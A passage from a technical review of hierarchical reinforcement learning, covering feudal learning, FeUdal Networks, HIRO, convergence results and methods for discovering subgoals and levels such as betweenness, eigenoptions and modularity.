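Two principles govern what passes between the levels. Under reward hiding, a manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out the task it was given, whether or not this helps with the manager's own task. Suppose the agent is in the north-west quarter of a maze, the goal is in the south-west, and the manager mistakenly commands "east". The sub-manager earns a reward for taking the agent east, even though this moves the agent further from the goal, and earns nothing for taking it south, even if the agent reaches the goal.

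This lets the lower levels learn from the start. A sub-manager can become good at going east before the agent has ever found the goal, much as a MAXQ subtask can learn from its pseudo-reward.

Under information hiding, a manager needs to know the state only at the level of detail at which it sets tasks. A sub-manager does not know what task its manager is trying to complete, and the manager does not know what choices its sub-manager makes. But it does need to know when a task is complete and roughly what it cost.

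Hiding information makes each level's problem smaller, but Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that it can lead to poor choices. A sub-manager that knew the wider plan could sometimes do better by ignoring a bad command. But if every sub-manager knew everything, each would face a problem as large as the original one.

### The maze experiment

Dayan and Hinton tested the system in a maze of 32 by 32 squares. They divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter into quarters, and so on. It takes five rounds to reach single squares, which gives six levels of action:

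| Level | Regions it distinguishes | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The whole maze | Search |
| The four levels in between | 4, 16, 64 or 256 | North, south, east, west, search |
| Bottom | 1,024 single squares | North, south, east, west |

The search action directs the levels below to look for the goal inside the current region instead of leaving it. A flat agent has no equivalent action. The bottom level cannot search because its squares are the smallest regions. The top-level manager, which has authority over all the others, can only search because there is nothing outside its region, so it never has a choice to make.

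When the agent moves into a new region, the system updates the values at that level only if the manager had commanded the lower levels to make that move, so the manager does not learn from accidental moves, even beneficial ones.

The feudal agent was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first. It wasted many moves because the lower levels had not yet learned to carry out commands, and it had to learn not to search in the wrong places. Later it learned much faster than the ordinary agent, since it could decide that the goal was in a distant part of the maze and go straight there. The pattern was similar after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. The agent was slow to stop searching the old location, but it had already learned to move around the maze. Across mazes of different sizes, the feudal agent overtook the ordinary one sooner when the task was more complex. Dayan and Hinton made little effort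 to tune either method, so they advise care in interpreting the results.

They also call the division into quarters "fairly arbitrary". Each region had to be connected, but nothing else about the maze required these boundaries, and they sometimes did harm. At one square in a smaller maze, for example, the trained agent usually went north although south was better.

They worried more that the higher levels might not have the Markov property. Suppose a wall divides a quarter in half, and the manager knows only that the agent is somewhere in that quarter. The agent is equally likely to be in either half, and the manager can send it east or south, with equally good prospects afterwards.

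| Command | Steps from the upper half | Steps from the lower half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| South | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Whichever is better for that half | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The manager cannot tell the halves apart, so its best policy is always to command "south", which takes 8 steps on average. If it could, the average would fall to 6. Dayan and Hinton warn that in worse cases the missing detail can make the problem insoluble.

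### Does feudal learning converge?

Dietterich objected that the feudal algorithm "does not converge to any well-defined optimal policy". He blamed information hiding, explaining in his paper on state abstraction that Dayan and Hinton had let managers ignore parts of the state without checking that this was safe, so the managers faced a partially observable problem. Under MAXQ's conditions, the manager in the example could not ignore the wall, because the agent's position relative to it affects the reward.

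Even if every level observes the full state, the same command leads to different results as the worker learns. The manager may stop choosing a good subgoal because the worker could not reach it early in training.

Carvalho, Melo and Santos (2023), in *Theoretical Remarks on Feudal Hierarchies and Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this difficulty need not prevent convergence. They model the two levels as two MDPs, in which the manager's MDP depends on the worker's policy. At each step, control stays with the worker with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise returns to the manager. Let $P_\omega$ be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities while the worker pursues subgoal $\omega$. The probabilities of where the agent will be when the manager next chooses are then

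$$P^h_\omega = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P_\omega^t = (1-\gamma)(I-\gamma P_\omega)^{-1}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The result changes smoothly with the worker's policy, so the manager's problem stabilizes as that policy converges. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent stays at its subgoal after reaching it. If the worker has a 10% chance of reaching the subgoal at each step, it succeeds before control returns 47% of the time. At 50% per step it succeeds 81.8% of the time, and at 51% it succeeds 82.1% of the time.

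Carvalho and colleagues prove that Q-learning at the upper level then converges, provided that the manager keeps trying every subgoal in every state and its step sizes shrink suitably. The argument extends to any number of levels. But their manager observes the full state, so the proof does not cover Dayan and Hinton's information hiding, and Dietterich's objection to the original system still stands. The proof also guarantees only that the manager will learn to make the best use of its workers, even if they have settled on poor policies.

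Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Reinforcement learning in convergently non-stationary environments* (Carvalho, Santos and Melo, 2025) also studies agents whose representation of the state changes as they learn. In *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Manenti and Iannelli, 2025), each level's problem depends on the other's policy. The manager sets a new subgoal every $T$ steps, and the worker takes account of rewards beyond the current subgoal, so the worker's problem depends on which subgoal the manager will set next.

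They solve this by making the worker learn faster than the manager. If $\alpha(n)$ is the worker's step size at update $n$ and $\beta(n)$ is the manager's, they require $\beta(n)/\alpha(n)$ to shrink to zero. The manager then changes so slowly that the worker can treat it as fixed, and the worker adapts so quickly that the manager can treat it as fully trained. Under this and some further conditions, both sets of values converge.

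Manenti and Iannelli interpret the result as the solution of a game between the two levels. It is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither level can improve its own reward by changing its policy alone. It is also a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the manager, as leader, chooses first, knowing that the worker will make its best response. This gives the manager's authority a formal meaning, although the theorem concerns two players and does not specify which kinds of decisions the leader makes.

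Recent systems apply a cruder version of the same idea. In *RMTL* (2026), a robot-manipulation method, the worker starts with some training and stays frozen for the first 50,000 steps of the manager's training, which helps keep the manager from settling too early on the same few choices. In *SCOPE* (2025), a method for text-based environments, the manager trains in a simulation that includes an already trained worker.

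### FeUdal Networks

Dayan and Hinton had to specify the regions by hand. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues let the agent learn its own space of goals. One part of the network turns each observation into a list of numbers, the latent state $s_t$. The manager outputs a goal $g_t$, a direction in the space of latent states. This direction might correspond to moving towards a ladder, but nobody specifies that in advance.

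The worker receives an intrinsic reward, which comes from inside the agent, for moving in the directions the manager has recently requested:

$$r^I_t = \frac{\cos(s_t - s_{t-1},\, g_{t-1}) + \cdots + \cos(s_t - s_{t-c},\, g_{t-c})}{c}$$

Each term is the cosine of the angle between the direction in which the latent state moved and the direction of an earlier goal. It is 1 if the two directions match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. With $c = 2$, a worker that followed one goal exactly and was 60 degrees off the other would receive $(1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75$. The manager learns from the task reward. It becomes more likely to set a goal in a given direction if moving that way over the next $c$ steps led to a better result than predicted.

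Vezhnevets and colleagues set $c$ to 10. The manager produces a new goal at every step, and the worker acts on a sum of the recent ones. $c$ is the horizon of each goal, measured in steps, so its value depends on the base time step. In one experiment, they trained an agent that repeated each action four times, then transferred it to a version without repeats. They had to multiply $c$ by four to keep the manager's time scale the same.

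In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, the feudal agent solved the first room in under 200 million training steps, while a flat agent with a similar number of parameters needed over 300 million. But the flat agent scored higher in *Alien*, *Seaquest* and *Breakout*.

Vezhnevets and colleagues also relaxed reward hiding. Their worker maximizes $R + \alpha R^I$, where $R$ is the return from the task, $R^I$ is the intrinsic return and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. When they trained the worker on the intrinsic reward alone, as Dayan and Hinton would have done, the agent performed worse. Manenti and Iannelli likewise found that their grid agent learned faster when the worker received some of the task reward.

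Vezhnevets and colleagues also tested a manager that looked only one step ahead, by reducing $c$ to 1. Performance fell, but less than it did with other changes, such as removing the intrinsic reward and training the goals through the worker. Most of the benefit of having a manager seems to have remained without the longer time scale.

### HIRO

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler goal space. In their method, HIRO, the manager's goal is a desired change in the agent's own observations, such as the position of a simulated four-legged robot and its limbs. The manager chooses a goal every $c$ steps. In between, a fixed rule adjusts the goal so that the target stays in the same place, and the worker's reward is minus its distance from the target:

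$$g_{t+1} = s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}, \qquad r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}\rVert$$

If the robot is at position 3 and the goal is +5, the target is 8. After the robot moves to 4, the goal becomes +4 and the worker's reward is −4. The worker gets useful feedback from its first step, whereas goals in a learned space provide little useful feedback until the agent has learned that space.

HIRO trains on old experience to reduce the amount of new data it needs, but old records can mislead the manager once the worker has changed. Suppose the manager once set a goal of five units forwards and the untrained worker moved one unit back. A trained worker would move forwards, so the old record would wrongly link that goal to a backward move. HIRO therefore replaces the recorded goal with one that would make the current worker likely to repeat the recorded actions, in this case probably "one unit back".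 It picks the best of ten candidates, which include the original goal and the change that actually occurred.

The robot reached the end of a maze in 99% of trials. It succeeded in 92% of trials when it had to push a block out of its way, and in 66% when it had to push one into a gap to make a bridge. A flat agent made almost no progress. Nachum and colleagues also tried to reproduce FeUdal Networks, whose code was not available. Their version failed on all three tasks, which may be due as much to the reproduction as to the original method.

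### Why hierarchy sometimes helps

A flat policy can be optimal in a fully observed MDP, so it is not obvious why adding a manager should help so much. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested four possible reasons on four tasks with the same kind of robot. Hierarchy might help because the manager learns over longer steps or explores over longer periods. The manager's actions might also be more meaningful than joint movements, which could make learning or exploration easier.

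They first separated two roles of the manager's interval, which was 10 steps in their standard agent. One setting controlled how far apart the states were in the manager's training data, and the other controlled how long each goal lasted while the agent gathered experience. For training, all intervals longer than one step worked about equally well. For exploration, longer intervals helped on three of the four tasks, but an agent that chose a new goal at every step still often made some progress.

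Next they trained a flat "shadow" agent, taking 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience and the rest from its own. The shadow agent did about as well as the hierarchical one on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. It did best with multi-step rewards, a standard technique in which each update to the agent's values uses the rewards from several steps.

Finally, they gave flat agents better ways to explore:

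- Explore & Exploit uses two flat agents. One pursues the task reward and the other walks to random places. Every few steps, a random draw gives control to one of them.
- Switching Ensemble uses five flat agents that all pursue the task reward, and picks one at random every few steps.

Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks.

| Possible benefit of hierarchy | Finding |
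|---|---|
| Learning over longer steps | Helps, but a flat agent can use multi-step rewards instead |
| Exploring over longer periods | Helps flat agents too |
| Learning with more meaningful actions | Negligible |
| Exploring with more meaningful actions | Helps flat agents too |

So most of the gain came from exploration, and most of that gain did not require a manager. In Explore & Exploit a random process picks the goals, and Switching Ensemble uses no goals. Nachum and colleagues restrict their conclusions to hierarchies with a fixed interval and to tasks like these. They did not test whether a hierarchical agent transfers better to new tasks.

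Newer work suggests that exploration does not fully explain the advantage of hierarchy. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) describes hierarchical methods that greatly outperform flat ones when the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and so does no exploring. The paper then trains a flat policy to reproduce what the hierarchy has learned, which suggests that a manager can be useful in training even if the finished agent has none.

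Manenti and Iannelli found some evidence of transfer when they moved the goal in their grid to a different room. An agent that had learned the old goal needed about 6,800 episodes to learn the new one, while an agent starting from scratch needed about 8,600. Both agents were hierarchical, so the comparison does not show that a flat agent would have transferred less well.

### Authority as a criterion

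A manager and a worker can be on different control levels even when they act equally often, because the manager determines what the worker is rewarded for. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) describes a task for two agents. One can see which of 12 landmarks is the target but cannot move, and the other can move but does not know the target. The first agent is the manager, and its messages determine which landmark the worker receives a reward for approaching. It would still be the manager if it sent a new message at every step, as often as the worker moves. Ahilan and Dayan made it repeat each message for eight steps because an untrained manager otherwise changes its message before the worker can get anywhere.

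Dividing levels by authority also fits SAE International's separation of strategic functions from the rest of driving, since a passenger who asks the driver to turn left is setting the driver a goal.

However, authority is a relation between two levels, and a hierarchy can repeat it any number of times. Ahilan and Dayan compare their hierarchy to a company, in which employees take objectives from their managers and may set objectives for more junior staff. A middle manager is thus both a worker and a manager. Dayan and Hinton's maze has six levels of action, and a maze twice as wide would have seven.

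This relation can divide the levels into exactly three classes. The top class would contain levels that set goals but receive none, the bottom class levels that receive goals but set none, and the middle class levels that do both. This division would apply to any chain of three or more levels and would not require measuring time. In the maze, the classes match the three rows of the table of actions.

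But the classes do not correspond well to strategic, tactical and operational control. The middle class would include both the choice between quarters of the maze and the choice between two-by-two blocks of squares. HIRO would have no tactical tier, since it has only two levels. It is also hard to find a level that belongs in the top class. The route planner in a ride-hailing car, for instance, receives its destination from the dispatching software, which serves the company's objectives. The top manager in the maze also pursues a reward that Dayan and Hinton chose. If the designer counts as part of the hierarchy, no level of the agent belongs in the top class.

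Strict reward hiding allows the top level to be defined by its source of reward, because only the highest manager learns from the task reward. In FeUdal Networks, however, the worker also learns from the task reward, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how much the manager's goals count relative to it. The manager's control over the worker through reward is then a matter of degree, and a cutoff at a particular weight would be as arbitrary as one at a particular number of seconds.

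The criterion also requires two decision-makers, and it is not always clear that there are two. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026), the part that sets subgoals in text and the part that pursues them may be separate modules or a single model. Similarly, when a human driver decides to take an exit and then steers towards it, we can describe the driver as a manager and a worker, but we could also describe the same movements with a flat policy that has neither.

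## Where boundaries between levels come from

In most of the methods described so far, a person draws the boundaries between levels. Sutton and colleagues decided that options should end in hallways, Dietterich wrote the task graph for the taxi, and Dayan and Hinton cut their maze into quarters. If the structure of a task determined the boundaries, an agent's levels would depend on its situation instead of its designer. Researchers have proposed several ways to find such boundaries, most of which look for parts of a task that are densely connected inside and loosely connected to one another.

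### Nearly decomposable systems

The idea goes back to economics. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Simon and Ando (1961) analysed systems whose variables form groups, with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. They showed that these systems, which they called nearly decomposable, behave like a set of separate groups in the short run and like a simpler system with one variable per group in the long run.

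Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) illustrates this with a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the partitions between cubicles within a room insulate poorly. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms may still differ widely. After several days, the temperature is almost the same throughout the building. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building behaves.

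Someone with only a table of heat flows between cubicles could work out which cubicles share a room. They would still have to decide how weak a link must be to count as a boundary, and Simon notes that fewer systems qualify under a stricter threshold. In chemistry, a threshold just below the strength of a covalent bond (80 to 100 kilocalories per mole) divides a substance into molecules. Lowering the threshold to just below the strength of a hydrogen bond (about 10) would group molecules held together by hydrogen bonds into one unit.

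### A chain with four states

The same analysis works for an agent that moves between states, with probabilities in place of heat flows. Suppose states A1 and A2 form one pair, and B1 and B2 form another. At each step, the agent crosses to the matching state of the other pair (from A1 to B1, for example) with probability $e$. Otherwise it moves to a random state in its own pair, which may be the state it is already in. With the states in the order A1, A2, B1, B2, the transition probabilities are

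$$P = \begin{pmatrix} \frac{1-e}{2} & \frac{1-e}{2} & e & 0 \\ \frac{1-e}{2} & \frac{1-e}{2} & 0 & e \\ e & 0 & \frac{1-e}{2} & \frac{1-e}{2} \\ 0 & e & \frac{1-e}{2} & \frac{1-e}{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern over the four states that each step multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue.

| Pattern over A1, A2, B1, B2 | Eigenvalue | What the pattern distinguishes |
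|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | $1$ | Nothing |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | $1-2e$ | One pair from the other |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | $e$ | A1 and B1 from A2 and B2 |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | $-e$ | A1 and B2 from A2 and B1 |

A pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks to $|\lambda|^t$ of its original size after $t$ steps. Its duration is $-1/\ln|\lambda|$ steps, the time it takes to fall to about 37% of that size.

| Probability of crossing, $e$ | Duration of the slow pattern (steps) | Duration of the fast patterns (steps) | Ratio |
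|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 0.22 | 228 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.43 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.83 | 1.3 |

When $e$ is 0.01, someone who knows where the agent was ten steps ago can name its current pair correctly 91% of the time, but can only guess which state of the pair it is in. The large gap between the two durations marks one boundary, between the pairs. When $e$ is 0.3, there is no clear gap. *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems* describes the condition for Ando and Simon's result as one significant eigenvalue per subsystem. When $e$ is 0.01, the chain has two pairs and two eigenvalues close to 1.

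These gaps have an advantage over durations in seconds because they do not depend on the base time step. If we sample the chain every tenth step, both durations are a tenth as long when counted in the new steps, and their ratio is still 228.

Three tiers would need two gaps, which are easy to produce by adding a copy of the four states. The agent crosses to the matching state of the copy with probability 0.0001, crosses between pairs with probability 0.01, and otherwise moves at random within its pair. The slowest pattern lasts about 5,000 steps, two others last about 50, and the remaining four last less than one. But another copy with an even rarer crossing would add a fourth band, and there is no mathematical reason to stop at three. The bands can also be hard to separate. If the agent crosses between copies with probability 0.003, the three slow patterns last 166, 50 and 38 steps, and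 whether they form one band or two depends on the chosen threshold.

The eigenvalues also depend on the agent's policy, so the boundary can move even when the states and available actions stay the same. Suppose crossing is one action and moving at random within the pair is another, so that $e$ is how often the agent chooses to cross. If the agent crosses 1% of the time, the boundary lies between the pairs. If it crosses 99% of the time, the pattern that distinguishes A1 and B1 from A2 and B2 has eigenvalue 0.99 and lasts about 100 steps. The agent then goes back and forth between A1 and B1 for a long time before it moves to A2 or B2, so a boundary now splits each pair.

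Many later methods avoid this dependence by ignoring how likely each move is. As Klissarov and colleagues describe, they draw a graph with a node for every state and connect two states if the agent can get from one to the other in a single step. For every value of $e$ between 0 and 1, the graph of the four-state chain is then the same ring, in which A1 connects to A2, A2 to B2, B2 to B1 and B1 to A1. All its states look alike, so a method that uses only the graph finds no boundary, even when the agent crosses between the pairs once in a hundred steps.

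### Bottlenecks

In most grids, the graph of state transitions is more informative. A grid of four rooms joined by narrow hallways has obvious bottlenecks, small sets of states that the agent must pass through to get from one large region to another. Early methods found bottlenecks from experience. Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto looked for states that were common on successful attempts at a task and rare on failed ones, so the agent had to succeed several times before it could find a subgoal.

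Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, gave the idea a general definition. The betweenness of a state $v$ measures how often it lies on the shortest paths between other states:

$$b(v) = \sum_{s \neq t \neq v} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}\, w_{st}$$

The denominator $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest routes from $s$ to $t$, and the numerator is the number of those that pass through $v$. The weight $w_{st}$ is how much travelling from $s$ to $t$ matters. A state becomes a subgoal if no neighbouring state has a higher betweenness, and the agent gets an option for reaching each subgoal.

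In the taxi task, the highest peaks are at the states where the taxi delivers a passenger, with lower peaks where it reaches the passenger and at two narrow points on the grid. Şimşek and Barto note that the resulting skills closely resemble those people write by hand for this task. This is good evidence that some boundaries come from the task itself, since the calculation used no information about what a passenger is.

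The skills also helped agents learn. Agents attempted 100 tasks with random goals in two grids and in a playroom with a bell, a ball and a toy monkey. Those with betweenness skills needed far fewer steps than those with only primitive actions. Skills for reaching randomly chosen states helped in some cases, but much less.

The designer still has to choose the weights $w_{st}$. For noughts and crosses, Şimşek and Barto gave a weight of 1 to paths that end in a win and 0 to all others. The peaks were then at positions where the player could win immediately or set up a fork, which threatens two winning moves at once. Move penalties also affect which states become subgoals. In a grid with no walls, they made the penalty for moves from dark squares 100 times as large as for moves from light ones. Two gaps between the dark areas became subgoals, much as doorways would. Methods that use only the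 connections between squares find no subgoals there, and the gaps would also stop being subgoals if the designer gave all the squares the same penalty.

A peak in betweenness does not prove that there is a boundary, either. In a plain corridor of five squares, the betweenness values are 0, 6, 8, 6 and 0, counting each journey in both directions with equal weights. The middle square is a peak, although only its distance from the ends distinguishes it. Any finite graph has a highest value, so this criterion always yields at least one subgoal.

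### Eigenoptions

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, turned eigenvectors directly into goals. They start from the graph Laplacian, $L = D - A$. The matrix $A$ records which states are connected, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the total of each row of $A$. Machado and colleagues use a rescaled version of $L$. Each eigenvector $u$ assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives an internal reward for moving to states with higher numbers:

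$$r(s,s') = u(s') - u(s)$$

An eigenoption is the policy that collects the most of this reward. It ends where the agent can collect no more.

We can apply this to the four-state chain by using the transition probabilities as the connection strengths. The Laplacian is then $I - P$, which has the same eigenvectors as $P$. With $e$ at 0.01, its slowest pattern, scaled to length 1, assigns 0.5 to A1 and A2 and −0.5 to B1 and B2. The reward is 1 for crossing from B to A, −1 for crossing back, and 0 for moving within a pair. The eigenoption therefore takes the agent to pair A and stops. Reversing the signs gives an option for going to pair B.

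In the four rooms, this method and the bottleneck method end options in different places. The first eigenoptions take the agent into individual rooms, and only the fifth ends at a doorway. Machado and colleagues argue that doorways are good for planning but can be bad for exploration. They measured how many steps, on average, an agent acting at random needs to get from one random state to another. Adding options that lead only to doorways increased this number, because the agent kept travelling between rooms and rarely reached the corners. The first few eigenoptions also increased it, but with enough of them the agent explored much faster than with primitive actions alone.

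Eigenoptions last for different lengths of time even in an empty 10-by-10 grid, where the fourth ends about twice as often as the second, so differences in duration do not by themselves show that a task has levels. The method always gives a graded series of options, whether or not the task has any divisions. Someone must decide where to cut the series off, which Machado and colleagues compare to choosing the size of a statistical model. Someone must also choose the discount factor used to learn each option, which affects the option's time scale. Yuu Jinnai and others later argued that a single option, based on the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue, is enough for exploration.

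Large tasks need approximations because a graph of every possible screen in a video game would be too large to write out. *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (2023) tests a version that estimates the eigenvectors with neural networks. Its agents collected reward faster even when the comparison included option discovery.

### The hierarchy that best explains a set of tasks

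Betweenness and eigenoptions rest on a guess about what makes an option useful. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) instead defined the best hierarchy as the one that makes it easiest to discover good behaviour across the tasks the agent will face.

They measure this with Bayesian model evidence. Each candidate hierarchy is a model, and the data are the optimal solutions to all the tasks. The evidence for a hierarchy is the probability that an agent equipped with it would produce those solutions if it chose its policies at random:

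$$p(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{hierarchy}) = \sum_{\pi} p(\text{behaviour} \mid \pi)\; p(\pi \mid \text{hierarchy})$$

The sum covers every policy $\pi$ the agent could have. Solway and colleagues prove that the hierarchy with the most evidence also minimizes both the geometric mean of the number of random attempts needed to find a solution and the number of bits needed to describe the solutions.

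The description length shows why the set of tasks matters. Suppose crossing a corridor takes five moves, each in one of four directions. Recording each move takes 2 bits, so the corridor adds 10 bits to the description of every task that includes it. With a subtask for the corridor, the agent needs those 10 bits only once. Each task then needs about 2.3 bits to select the subtask from five choices, the four directions and the subtask itself.

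| Tasks that include the corridor | Bits without the subtask | Bits with the subtask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 33.2 |

A subtask for the corridor is worth having only if at least two tasks use it, so whether the corridor forms a unit depends on what other tasks the agent will have to do.

Solway and colleagues used every shortest-path problem in a graph as their set of tasks. In a grid of rooms, the best hierarchy had subtasks for reaching the doorways. An agent with these subtasks learned much faster than a flat agent, while an agent with subtasks for reaching corners learned much more slowly than either. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, the best hierarchy divided the states into three regions by which peg held the largest disk.

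They also ran four experiments to test whether people divide tasks in the same way. In the first, 40 participants learned a network of locations to make deliveries, and the researchers recorded which three locations they chose. In the third, participants judged whether a given location was on the shortest route for a delivery, and the researchers compared response times for bottlenecks and other locations. The fourth used the Tower of Hanoi. Solway and colleagues conclude that people spontaneously discover the optimal hierarchy.

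The experiments give weaker support to the claim that model evidence is the exact criterion. In the graphs that Solway and colleagues used, the optimal hierarchy divides the task at bottlenecks, so a person who only noticed bottlenecks would make much the same choices. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* later took into account how much computation is required, which would give two people with the same tasks a reason to divide them differently.

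### Planning time and repeated subproblems

Another way to judge a set of options is by how much planning it saves. In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) looked for the smallest set of options that lets value iteration produce accurate values within a given number of passes.

If any option is allowed, the single option that saves the most planning time is the optimal policy for the whole task, which leaves the agent with nothing else to decide. Saving planning time does not by itself produce intermediate levels. Jinnai and colleagues therefore concentrate on "point options", each of which can start in only one state and end in only one state.

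They prove that finding the smallest set is NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. The proof uses the set-cover problem, in which the aim is to choose as few subsets as possible so that together they contain every item. It turns each set-cover problem into a planning problem:

1. Each item becomes a state three steps from the goal.
2. Each subset becomes a state two steps from the goal, and the agent can reach it from any of its items.
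3. Accurate values spread by one step per pass, so the items normally need three passes.
4. An option that goes straight from a subset to the goal makes that subset accurate after one pass and its items accurate after two.

To finish in two passes with as few options as possible, the designer must choose subsets that cover all the items. For instance, if the items are 1 to 5 and the subsets are {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}, the designer needs two options.

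Even finding a nearly optimal set of options is hard in general. When actions have deterministic outcomes, Jinnai and colleagues can guarantee a set that is larger than the best one by at most a factor proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size. David Abel's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reports that options found by approximation were nearly as good as the best ones in simple experiments. But the approximation takes more computation than solving the original task, and Jinnai and colleagues recommend it only as a benchmark for faster methods.

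These results show that an agent with a single task may have no reason to look for the best boundaries, though the task may still have natural ones. The search is more worthwhile if the agent can reuse its options. Wen and colleagues (2020) studied tasks that contain the same subproblem many times. For example, in a hotel with 100 identical rooms of 25 squares each, a flat planner has to work out values for 2,500 squares. A planner that knows the rooms are identical can solve one room's 25 squares, then plan the route between rooms. If every room is furnished differently, there are 100 separate problems and most of the saving disappears. Klissarov and colleagues cite this work for the point that the efficiency gain depends on the structure the hierarchy exploits.

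This gives a boundary the clear purpose of marking off a part of the task that occurs elsewhere. But someone has to decide how similar two rooms must be to count as the same. Repetition is also little help in assigning behaviors to tiers, because a route can recur as often as a turn of the wheel.

### How many levels

Most of these methods produce a single layer of options above the primitive actions, so a subgoal for delivering the passenger and one for reaching a narrow point on the grid are on the same level. Solway and colleagues restricted their hierarchies to one layer of subtasks to keep the calculations manageable, although their definition allows more.

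In *Learning Abstract Options* (2018), Matthew Riemer, Miao Liu and Gerald Tesauro extended option-critic, which learns its own options, to hierarchies of any depth. They found that more than two levels can help when a problem is complex enough. The agent learns what each level does and when its options end, but the designers fix the number of levels before training.

Evans and Şimşek (2023), in *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning*, let an algorithm find the number of levels. It divides the state graph into clusters and tries to maximize their modularity,

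$$\sum_i \big( w_i - \rho\, a_i^2 \big)$$

where $w_i$ is the share of all connections that lie inside cluster $i$, and $a_i$ is the share with at least one end in it. The resolution parameter $\rho$ controls how strongly the measure penalizes large clusters. The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Every state starts as its own cluster.
2. States move to neighbouring clusters for as long as this raises the modularity.
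3. Each cluster becomes a single node in a new, smaller graph.
4. The process repeats on the new graph until the modularity stops rising.

Each round adds one level, with skills for moving between neighbouring clusters. These skills call the skills of the level below.

The results often look sensible. In a grid of rooms, the third of four levels has one cluster for each room, the lower levels divide the rooms into smaller areas, and the top level merges two rooms. The Tower of Hanoi has one level for each of the three largest disks. The number of levels grows slowly with the size of the task, reaching eight in an office building with 1,000 floors and about a million states. Agents with the full hierarchy also learned faster than agents with the same skills but no levels.

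The number of levels still depends on choices made by Evans and Şimşek. They discarded any level whose clusters averaged fewer than four states, because moving between such small clusters takes only a step or two. In the Tower of Hanoi, the algorithm finds one level when $\rho$ is 10, adds a second when $\rho$ falls to 3.3, and finds up to four at lower values.

The four-state chain shows why. Let $e$ be 0.01 and use the transition probabilities as the connection strengths. When $\rho$ is 0.05, the value Evans and Şimşek normally used, two separate pairs have a modularity of about 0.96 and a single cluster has 0.95, so the algorithm keeps the pairs separate. When $\rho$ is 0.01, the separate pairs have about 0.985 and the single cluster has about 0.99, so the algorithm merges the pairs.

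The table lists what each method needs before it can find a boundary.

| Method | What someone must supply | Layers above primitive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-decomposability (Ando and Simon) | Transition probabilities under one policy, and a threshold for weak links | One for each gap |
| Betweenness (Şimşek and Barto) | The state graph, costs, and a weight for each journey | One |
| Eigenoptions (Machado and colleagues) | The state graph, a discount factor, and the number of options | One |
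| Model evidence (Solway and colleagues) | A set of tasks with their optimal solutions | One in their tests |
| Planning time (Jinnai and colleagues) | The full MDP, starting values, a required accuracy, and a limit on passes or options | One |
| Modularity (Evans and Şimşek) | The state graph, a resolution, and a minimum cluster size | Up to eight in their tests |

Language models offer a different source of boundaries, because they contain general knowledge about how people divide up tasks. In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), however, the designers determine the boundaries and the language model names the options. An agent fetches coffee and mail in a simulated office, which the designers describe with four facts: whether the agent has the coffee, whether it has the mail, and whether it has delivered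 each of them. An option ends when one of these facts changes. The model then names the option, for example as a trip from the coffee to the office, so that the agent can reuse it in a similar task. If the designers also listed which room the agent was in, the same trip would be split into several options.

Klissarov and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear what makes a temporal structure good. They doubt that any one kind is best in every environment, and warn that finding a structure can take more data and computation than solving the task without it. They report that researchers do not generally understand how aiming for bottlenecks helps an agent earn more reward or plan faster.

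The number of levels can change as an agent learns, even when the task and settings stay fixed. Evans and Şimşek let an agent wander through the rooms and extended its hierarchy as it discovered new states. The hierarchy had two levels after the agent had visited 30 states, three after 60, and five once the agent had seen every possible move. By this measure, a driver who has just moved to a city has fewer levels of control than one who has lived there for years, even when both drive the same route.

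## Time scales in language-model agents

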